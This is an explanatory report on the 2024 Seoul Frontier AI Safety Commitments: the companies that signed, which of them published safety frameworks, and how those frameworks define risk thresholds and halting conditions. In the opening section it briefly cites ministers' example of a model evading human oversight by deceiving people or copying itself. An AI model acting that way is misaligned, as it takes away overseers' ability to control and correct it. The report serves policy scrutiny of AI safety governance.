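# The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit and how companies kept them

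## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI companies made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most advanced models. Each also agreed to set thresholds at which those risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Four more companies had joined by February 2025.

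The promises apply only to "frontier AI", which the signatories define as general-purpose models that can handle many kinds of task and whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. The signatories do not define "severe risks". The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave examples, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. One was a model that helps people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model that can evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself.

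### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that developers of unusually powerful AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies and agreed on the importance of working together to test new models.

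Seoul was a smaller follow-up, held partly online, that produced several documents with easily confused names. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government. The 27 countries and the European Union that signed the Ministerial Statement aimed to develop shared risk thresholds. Fourteen firms signed a Seoul AI Business Pledge, which Computer Weekly distinguishes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Only the Frontier AI Safety Commitments contain the promise to halt.

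The companies' deadline for publishing their frameworks was the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, put attendance at more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries and described a turn from safety towards AI adoption and investment. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration (DW, 2025). The summit might have served as a public check on the frameworks, but CSIS noted that none of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments presented its framework there. According to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, the organisers had left any follow-up on the frameworks out of the programme.

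### The idea behind the pledge

The companies' promise in Seoul goes back to an idea from the previous year, which METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, a developer says in advance what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and tests its models as they improve. If a test shows a capability beyond that level, the developer strengthens its protections before going further, or pauses if it can't.

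METR hoped the scheme would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. The two groups don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because the pause depends on what the tests find. METR itself said this works only if the tests are good enough.

In its biological-weapons example, a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work. The developer would then need two kinds of mitigation, or measures to lower the risk. One keeps users from getting that help, through monitoring, restrictions on use or training the model to refuse. The other is security strong enough to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could run it without the restrictions. The developer should not deploy the model, even internally, unless it can keep users from getting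 the help. If its security is too weak, it should protect the weights as well as it can and avoid building further models with such capabilities until its security improves.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put a policy of this kind into effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause scaling its models, or delay deploying them, whenever its safety procedures fell behind. Within weeks the British government took up the idea, and at its request six companies published safety policies before the Bletchley summit: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* announced them on 27 October 2023, together with *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), the government's long list of practices companies could adopt. That list already included most of the terms used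 in the Seoul commitments: risk thresholds, mitigations tied to each threshold, and an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place.

The government expressly declined to mandate any item on the menu. It suggested that companies "prepare to pause", while the Seoul signatories went clearly further and committed themselves not to proceed. On some other points, discussed below, the signatories promised less than the menu suggested.

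### Who signed, and what "voluntary" means

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the original sixteen signatories. Comparing that list with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of all the signatories and their frameworks, identifies the four that joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was updated on 7 February 2025 to add organisations, and MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported the same four names that day.

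| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Some of the signatories train the most capable models in the world, while NVIDIA mainly designs chips and Samsung mainly makes electronics. A company whose models trail the leaders can argue that none of them meets the definition of frontier AI, and that much of the text therefore doesn't apply to it. The promise to publish a framework doesn't depend on that definition. Some important developers never signed, including DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose free chatbot had sent NVIDIA's share price down shortly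 before the list of signatories grew.

The commitments are voluntary. No regulator can enforce them, no auditor checks on the companies, and there is no penalty for a breach. Nobody is assigned to receive or read the frameworks, and the text has no procedure for handling complaints or removing a company from the list. The only check is public scrutiny, since anyone can compare what a company does with the commitments it signed and the framework it promised to publish.

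### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, reproduces the commitments in full. In the preamble, the companies promise the framework and affirm existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly what their models can and cannot do. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, grouped under three "outcomes": managing risk, being accountable, and being transparent.

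In **Paragraph I**, companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model. They promise to do this before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". The assessments should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the mitigations work and, again as appropriate, outside test results.

**Paragraph II** covers thresholds and requires more than any other paragraph. A company must set out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", assess whether a model has crossed them, and monitor how close it is. It should define them with input from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate, and keep them in line with international agreements that its home government has joined. It should also explain how it arrived at the thresholds and give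 specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. Even a sensible list of worrying capabilities does not satisfy paragraph II if the framework gives no reasons or examples.

In Paragraph III, the companies promised to describe how they would choose and apply mitigations, including both changes to the model's behaviour and security for unreleased weights.

Under **Paragraph IV**, companies will set out "explicit processes" for a model whose risks meet or exceed the thresholds. These must include processes to go on developing and deploying the model "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The last sentence, which made the headlines, covers the extreme case. The companies promise "not to develop or deploy" a model at all if no mitigation is enough to bring its risks under the thresholds.

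The ordinary rule in paragraph IV matters more in practice than the extreme one. Under it, a company may not proceed until it has assessed the residual risk, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous.

In **paragraph V**, the companies promise to keep investing in this work and to contribute to standards and the science of risk assessment. In **paragraph VI**, they promise to adhere to paragraphs I to V and to assign people and resources to do so. A company that publishes a good framework and then ignores it has broken paragraph VI.

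**Paragraph VII** commits companies to public transparency about how they carry out the rest, except for information that would increase risk, or that would give away commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share the more detailed material with trusted actors such as their home governments, as appropriate. The British menu of 2023 was more specific. It suggested that companies tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before deployment.

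Under **paragraph VIII**, companies agree to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" make this only a duty to disclose, so a company that involves no outsiders still keeps the commitment if it says so. The 2023 menu listed external verification, with independent audits as an example.

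### What the company decides for itself

The commitments leave most of the important judgements to each company. A company sets its own thresholds, and input from others does not bind it. It also decides whether its mitigations are adequate, because the residual-risk test in paragraph IV depends on what "they assess", where "they" means the companies. Two developers with identical models could therefore reach opposite decisions and both keep the promise.

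The word "threshold" causes a less obvious difficulty. The signatories may define thresholds by what a model can do, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors. Suppose a company picks a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A filter on the model's answers lowers the risk but doesn't change the underlying model's capability, so the model stays above the threshold however good the filter is. "Residual risks below the thresholds" therefore has no clear meaning until the company adds a second standard for how much protection is enough at that level of capability. If a framework omits that standard, the halt depends on a judgement that nobody outside the company can anticipate.

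The companies also left "develop" and "deploy" undefined. METR's example had counted internal use as deployment. The Seoul signatories did not say whether it counts, though a company's staff can use a powerful model heavily for months before the public hears of it.

The preamble also says that the companies' approaches to meeting the three outcomes "may evolve", so long as they explain the change and their reasons in public. Read narrowly, this lets companies change only their methods, for example by adopting a better test or revising a threshold. But the preamble refers to approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the promise to halt in paragraph IV. Read broadly, it would therefore let a company drop that promise if it published its reasons. The wording allows both readings, but the narrow one seems better, since a promise that a company could cancel just by explaining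 why would have little value.

The commitments limit this freedom in one sentence at the very end, among the definitions: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." "We will not release a model that poses unacceptable risk" is not a threshold in this sense, because no finding about a model could show that the company had crossed it. The sentence doesn't specify who should be able to make the assessment. The UK government had been clearer in 2023, when it proposed defining thresholds by observations specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It also conceded that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to catch every risk reliably. Some vagueness in a framework may therefore be honest, but it is harder to excuse where a company could have named a test and used a vague adjective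 instead.

### The reception in May 2024

Most of the experts the UK government quoted in its announcement were pleased. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitment to halt models that present extreme risks, and said it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, the head of METR, was glad to see many parties agree to set out red lines. Her organisation had written the year before that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

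Press coverage was less enthusiastic. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, pointed out that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no specific thresholds and did not cover competitors that had not joined. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* quoted Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it. In the same article, the security engineer Joseph Thacker noted the lack of consequences.

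Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that four major developers had already agreed, around the time of the Bletchley summit, to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Politico reported that three of the four had still not provided that access by late April 2024. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. A spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

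### A worked case

Paragraph IV would permit the approach of an invented company, Alder, whose published framework has one threshold, for biological weapons. To test a new model against it, Alder recruits 100 people with a basic biology degree and asks each to plan the production of a known pathogen. Fifty use the model with its safeguards switched off, and fifty use only the internet. Experts judge which plans would work. Alder sets the threshold at a gap of 20 percentage points between the two groups' shares of workable plans, and will measure residual risk by repeating the trial with the safeguards switched on.

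In the first trial, 18 of the 50 people with the model succeed (36%), compared with 4 of the 50 without it (8%). The margin is 28 points, so the model has crossed the threshold. Alder has not yet broken its commitments, and whether it does depends on how it responds.

| What Alder does next | Has it kept paragraph IV? |
|---|---|
| It adds filters and checks on customers. A second trial gives a margin of 6 points. It judges theft of the weights unlikely and releases the model. | Yes |
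| The second trial gives 24 points. It holds the model back and halts further development until new safeguards bring the margin down to 6. | Yes |
| No safeguard gets the margin below 20. It abandons the model. | Yes; this is the extreme case |
| The second trial gives 24 points. It releases anyway, because a competitor already sells a model just as dangerous. | No |
| It adds the filters and releases the model without assessing what risk is left. | No |
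| The filters work, but its security is too weak to keep thieves from the weights. It carries on training a stronger version. | No |
| The second trial gives 24 points. It cancels the release, but its engineers use the model every day. | Unclear |
| After the first trial it raises the threshold to 30 points, publishes its reasons and releases the model without safeguards. | Doubtful |

The Seoul commitments make no exception for what a company's competitors have done. METR had proposed one in 2023, under which a developer that had exhausted other ways of stopping dangerous rivals might in some scenarios continue scaling if it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Seoul signatories did not adopt this disclosure requirement either.

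In the last case, a critic would have a stronger argument than Alder, though no tribunal exists to settle the dispute. Alder can point to the preamble, since it changed its approach and gave reasons. But paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined" thresholds, and a threshold that a company changes after seeing the result is not pre-defined in any useful sense.

If Alder had written "significant uplift" instead of "20 percentage points", nobody could give any of these answers. Alder could call a margin of 28 points insignificant and release the model, and no one could show that it had breached paragraph IV. Alder would have gone wrong earlier, by setting a threshold that nobody can assess.

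Outsiders see very little of this. In both the first and fifth cases, the public gets a new model with filters. It can tell the two cases apart only from Alder's own account of its testing, and paragraph VII lets Alder withhold details it considers dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Four questions about each signatory follow from the text, and they need different evidence:

1. **Did the company publish a safety framework?** A dated public document settles this.
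2. **Does the framework contain what the company promised?** This takes a reading of the framework against paragraphs I to VIII: thresholds with reasons and examples, mitigations, a process for halting, an account of who checks.
3. **Is it firm?** A framework can have every required part and still commit the company to little, if the thresholds are vague or the duty to halt has exceptions.
4. **Did the company obey it?** Here the words of the framework are no help. The evidence has to come from what the company tested, decided and released when it had a model near the line.

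A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the next. Alder could publish on time, satisfy every paragraph, set its threshold to the exact percentage point, and still release the model at 24 percent.

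## Who published a safety framework, and when

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, the month after the Paris deadline. Six had published nothing, and the other two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents about ordinary product governance. The count comes from METR, which keeps an index of the frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), updated that December, listed the same twelve companies.

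| Company | Document | First published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Before Seoul |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | December 2023 | Before Seoul |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Before Seoul |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Mid-2024 | By Paris |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Mid-2024 | By Paris |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | By Paris |
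| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | By Paris |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | By Paris |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | By Paris |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | By Paris |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025 (draft); 20 August 2025 (final) | Draft by Paris, final version after |
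| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Just before or just after Paris |
| IBM | Trustworthy AI at scale | 7 February 2025 | By Paris, but a summary of existing governance |
| Samsung | AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Around Paris, but about AI on consumer devices |
| 01.AI | None | | Nothing by December 2025 |
| Inflection AI | None | | Nothing by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | | Nothing by December 2025 |
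| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | Nothing by December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | None | | Nothing by June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | None | | Nothing by June 2026 |

The table gives the first version of each document, because the companies promised to publish by a certain date. Some of the current versions have different names. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has replaced its Frontier AI Framework, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) has replaced its Risk Management Framework. Anthropic's framework has kept its name but, according to METR, had reached its ninth version by the middle of 2026.

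### Six defaulters or eight

Sources put the number of companies that failed to publish a framework at either six or eight, depending on whether they include IBM and Samsung. The counts are also hard to compare because some start from the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul and others from the twenty on the list since February 2025.

| | Framework | Document that doesn't fit | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
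| Sixteen original signatories | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Four later signatories | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All twenty | 12 | 2 | 6 |

So "ten of sixteen published" and "fourteen of twenty published something" are both correct, and they describe the same facts.

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) three days before the Paris summit. In it, the company recalls signing the Seoul commitments and describes a governance system that "aligns with the Seoul commitments' core objectives". Most of the text describes things IBM already had: its ethics principles, data management, open-source toolkits and many partnerships. The most concrete item is a guide for developers using its Granite models, which covers preparing data, training, testing for vulnerabilities and gathering feedback. The document does not set a level of risk at which IBM would hold a model back.

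Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is more technical, though only five pages long, and covers AI that runs on consumer electronics. Evaluators test models for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and reliability, and a red team attacks them to find weaknesses. If the tests reveal a problem, the developers consider retraining the model or choosing a safer one. This approach is sensible for a phone business, but the framework doesn't address weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control.

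On its *AI Ethics* page, last updated in June 2026, Samsung says it joined the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and counts the announcement of its framework as part of fulfilling that pledge. But Samsung promised to publish a framework for severe risks in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate pledge from the same summit that the page doesn't mention. Samsung may have confused the two names.

Eight is probably the better figure. The signatories promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks", as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a research non-profit, quotes the text, and neither document has that focus. IBM's promise to publish applies even if the models it sells to banks, hospitals and telephone companies are far from the frontier.

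Some of the twelve, however, do not clearly meet the same standard. Cohere's framework covers risks such as malware and illegal discrimination, but according to METR's analysis it contains neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting. METR counts it and leaves out IBM's. METR may have good reasons for this, but the two companies are more alike than the labels "published" and "not published" suggest.

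xAI is another borderline case. METR's March 2025 index has its framework as a draft, and the final version carries the date 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline. Someone who insisted on a finished document by the Paris summit would therefore credit nine of the original sixteen companies, where METR credits ten. xAI took a more generous view of its own position. In July 2025 it answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, by choosing the option "Published & Implementation in progress". The published text was still the draft.

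### What the dates say about the pledge

Three of the twelve frameworks already existed when the companies signed, so the companies that wrote them had already kept the promise to publish one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, dates the first frameworks to late 2023. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published its framework four days before the Seoul summit.

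In a post before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) openly cited its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 as aligning with its commitments from both Bletchley and Seoul. It also released a longer progress report, *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), and promised a revised framework later that year. It kept the promise, and METR was listing Version 2 by December. Reusing an older document seems fair, because the Seoul text specifies what a framework must contain and doesn't require a new one.

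METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The next edition (METR, 2025) added nine more, which are better evidence than the first three that the pledge had some effect. Of these, Magic and Naver had published in the middle of 2024, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published in February 2025, in the days before the Paris summit.

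Six companies in three countries finished a safety framework at the same time, so the deadline very likely caused at least the timing. It is less clear whether the deadline caused the companies to write the frameworks at all, since Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had each published a safety policy at the British government's request in 2023 and might have produced a framework eventually. The evidence that the Seoul commitments led to the frameworks is stronger for G42 and Cohere, which the government hadn't asked for a policy in 2023.

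Among the late signatories, Magic had published a framework months before its name appeared on the British government's list. NVIDIA joined on 7 February 2025 and had published its framework by March, so it either just met the deadline or missed it by a few weeks.

### The companies that published nothing

The six signatories that published no framework include all three Chinese ones, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. The others are Mistral in France, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Inflection in the United States. A later edition of METR's index, published after xAI had finished its framework, lists the same six.

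On paper, 01.AI and MiniMax have the best excuse for missing the deadline, because they signed only three days before it. It would be harsh to expect a serious framework in that time, although they knew the date when they signed. The original signatories had 265 days between the Seoul and Paris summits. The same amount of time would have given 01.AI and MiniMax until 30 October 2025, but METR's count of companies with published frameworks was still twelve in December.

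Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, has given contradictory answers about whether it has a framework. In the July 2025 survey, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had published a framework and was implementing it. A year later, in the survey for the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it chose "No official Safety Framework published (yet)". The 2025 answer was probably wrong, because METR had always listed Zhipu as not having published a framework, and the Institute's own grading sheet matches the later answer.

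Zhipu may have meant an internal document. It also told the Institute in 2025 that it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model crossed its threshold for unacceptable risk, and it could hardly have that policy without some idea of where the threshold is. If such a document exists, Zhipu may have done part of the work. But it had promised to publish its framework, and a threshold that only the company and perhaps a regulator can see is of no use to the public.

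Zhipu has come closest to giving a reason, though it was answering a slightly different question. The Institute asked companies whether they had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, safe and under control. In 2025 Zhipu replied that it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. In 2026 its reason was that the field was developing quickly and many uncertainties remained.

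Neither reason is a good defence for missing the Seoul deadline. A company is supposed to write its framework before its models become dangerous, so it can't wait until they are. Uncertainty is a better argument, but the companies that published faced it too, and most dealt with it by revising their frameworks later.

Mistral did not answer the 2026 survey. According to the Future of Life Institute, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called warnings about extreme AI risks "distraction tactics" and argued that large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. He didn't offer this as a reason for not publishing a framework, but someone with that view would not be in a hurry to write one. The view also seems at odds with Mistral's signature on a document about severe risks.

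Mistral has since signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter*, providers of models with systemic risk commit to creating a framework, implementing it and notifying the EU's AI Office of it. Notifying the office doesn't make a framework public, so Mistral could produce one that the public never sees. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence for its index until 3 June 2026, still listed Mistral's framework as unpublished and gave the company the lowest overall score of the nine it graded.

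The Institute doesn't grade the remaining four companies (Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and MiniMax), so METR's December 2025 count is the latest record for them.

### China's own commitments

Chinese companies had made promises of this kind at home, so the absence of all three Chinese signatories does not mean that such companies were unwilling to make them. Two weeks before the Paris summit, Singer (2025) compared these pledges with Western ones in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. According to METR, the article shows how China's AI Safety Commitments "mirror" the ones from Seoul.

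The domestic commitments matter mainly because they include DeepSeek and Alibaba, which never signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba's Qwen models are among China's best known. The list of Seoul signatories therefore omits some Chinese companies that have made safety promises. The domestic pledge does not release Zhipu, 01.AI or MiniMax from their Seoul commitments. As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and it attributed much of the companies' ratings to Chinese regulation.

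The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that isn't a Seoul signatory, has published more about managing frontier AI risk than the three Chinese companies that signed, so a general obstacle to publishing in China can't explain the gap either. The laboratory has a frontier risk framework and publishes the results of applying it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is version 1.5 of its risk assessment, issued in February 2026. The comparison is imperfect because an institute has less to lose commercially than a company does.

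### How the governments handled the deadline

None of the three host governments, Britain, South Korea and France, appears to have taken on the job of checking who had published.

The UK government has updated its page for the commitments only once, on 7 February 2025, three days before the frameworks were due. Officials added the new signatories but did not record which companies had published frameworks. MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment on the additions and got no response.

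On the same day, the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a tool for reporting on a separate set of promises, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment and security, and the OECD publishes every submission in full. The Seoul signatories backing the tool include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLex.

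This comes close to providing what the Seoul commitments lacked: a standard form, someone to receive it and a public record of who had submitted one. But companies can still choose not to take part. Of the six G7-based companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made submissions by June 2026, while Meta, xAI and Mistral had not.

A columnist in the Deccan Herald complained that the Paris summit's 799-word closing statement focused more on economic opportunity than on advancing the measures from Bletchley and Seoul.

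There seems to be no official list of which companies complied. The available lists come from outside government: METR's index, the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets, and the Seoul Commitment Tracker, a civil-society project. Even *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, uses that tracker in its account of the deadline.

This is a bit surprising, because publication is easy to check. The only question was whether each of the twenty companies had published a framework, and only a handful of the answers needed judgement. A government could have written to the eight companies whose cases were doubtful and published their replies. Mistral and Zhipu would then have had to explain themselves or publicly decline to.

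### Publishing and doing

A company's place in the first column of METR's count shows little more than that a document exists. METR warns that listing a framework is not an endorsement of its substance. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the research group SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks and found their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

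Publishing a framework also doesn't show that a company has put it into practice. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had done so. Anthropic and Meta answered that they had substantially implemented theirs. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented its own, although the Institute's grading sheet lists DeepMind's framework as still in progress. OpenAI, two and a half years after publishing its first framework, described implementation of its current one as "in progress". These are the companies' own descriptions, and Zhipu's 2025 answer is a reason to treat them with caution.

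## What the frameworks say about thresholds and halting

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve published frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks had all three elements, because different companies lacked each one.

| Company | Capability thresholds | Halts deployment | Halts development |
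|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes |
| Naver | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No |

Naver, NVIDIA and Cohere published frameworks without the thresholds that paragraph II requires. Another eight signatories had no framework for severe risks, so eleven of the twenty had no published threshold. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, so a framework needs to provide for halting both. A company that left one out is still bound by its Seoul commitment, but it has not set out the "explicit processes" that paragraph IV also requires.

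METR recorded whether each framework included an element, and some of its decisions were close. It credited NVIDIA with a development halt for a passing reference to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". It gave Magic no credit for a deployment halt, although Magic requires mitigations before wide release if its tests find a dangerous capability. Another reader could easily have decided either case differently.

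Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, had published its own guide in March 2025. *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, divides a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The twelve texts are weakest in the first area. All twelve describe deployment mitigations and some form of accountability, but three have no capability threshold at which stronger mitigations are due.

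The frameworks' wording below is as of December 2025, and some of it has since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) added a new kind of capability level in April. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

### From a threat to a decision

To set a threshold, a company first describes a threat and identifies the ability a model would need to make it real. It then needs a test for that ability, safeguards to match it, and someone to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all these steps for biological weapons.

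OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It distinguishes two biological threats. One is more frequent terrorist attacks with known agents. The other is a new agent, as deadly and contagious as the worst existing ones, that could kill millions.

OpenAI sets separate capability thresholds for each type of threat. For biological and chemical threats, a model reaches "High" if it gives meaningful help to novices with a basic technical background, enabling them to create a known threat. OpenAI measures this help against what the same people could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or new agent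 without human intervention.

OpenAI's evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to its release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what an attacker could get from it. Automated tests come first, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The framework doesn't give the scores. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies. The committee's finding "reflects holistic judgment", so a high score alone doesn't determine it.

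At the High threshold, OpenAI requires stronger security for the model and safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model outside the company. These safeguards could include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users, or restricting access to people OpenAI trusts. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

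Staff write a report on how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The chief executive can also act without the group, whose members the company's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The board can reverse the decision.

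This chain gives OpenAI the second standard that a capability threshold needs, but OpenAI puts no number on "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI considers Alder's method, which repeats the original trial with safeguards switched on, to be flawed. The objection is reasonable, because a model trained to refuse will do badly in such a trial even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals in an afternoon. OpenAI instead checks each safeguard separately, which is probably more informative but gives outsiders no single result to compare with the threshold.

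The Critical level, where the framework's strictest instruction applies, is less settled. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it had no model at that level and expected to update the framework before it had one.

### Other ways to draw the line

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) has a biological threshold much like OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic must make the case that a model is far enough below it. If Anthropic can't, it acts as though the model had crossed the threshold. The difference matters because the tests are often inconclusive, and OpenAI's process leaves its committee to weigh inconclusive results.

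The companies also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses the online resources available in 2023, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) uses a world without generative AI. According to METR, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. The passage gives no date for this comparison. If "tools" includes other companies' chatbots, Amazon's threshold rises whenever those chatbots improve, which wouldn't happen with a fixed baseline. A model could then stay under the threshold even if it were as dangerous as one that crossed it two years earlier.

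Thresholds also depend on how often and how thoroughly a company tests its models. METR found that nine frameworks include a testing schedule, but only seven state an intention to draw out a model's full capabilities. Anthropic runs a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Naver, which has no capability threshold, plans to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has grown sixfold. A company that follows such a schedule still needs a threshold to judge when the results are bad enough to act on.

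**Meta** starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, or the automated takeover of a well-defended company's network. For each outcome, it lists "threat scenarios", the steps that could lead to it, and assesses how much a model would help someone carry them out. A model that gives significant help but doesn't enable a whole scenario is High risk, and Meta will not release it. A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario is Critical if the risk can't be mitigated, and Meta will stop developing it.

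This approach focuses on the harm itself, so a high test score matters only if it makes an attack more feasible. But it requires more judgement. When a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses and investigates whether the attacker would still face other barriers. If so, it adds new threat scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This may only correct a flawed scenario, but it also lets Meta respond to a crossed threshold by changing the threshold, which fits poorly with the "pre-defined" thresholds of paragraph IV.

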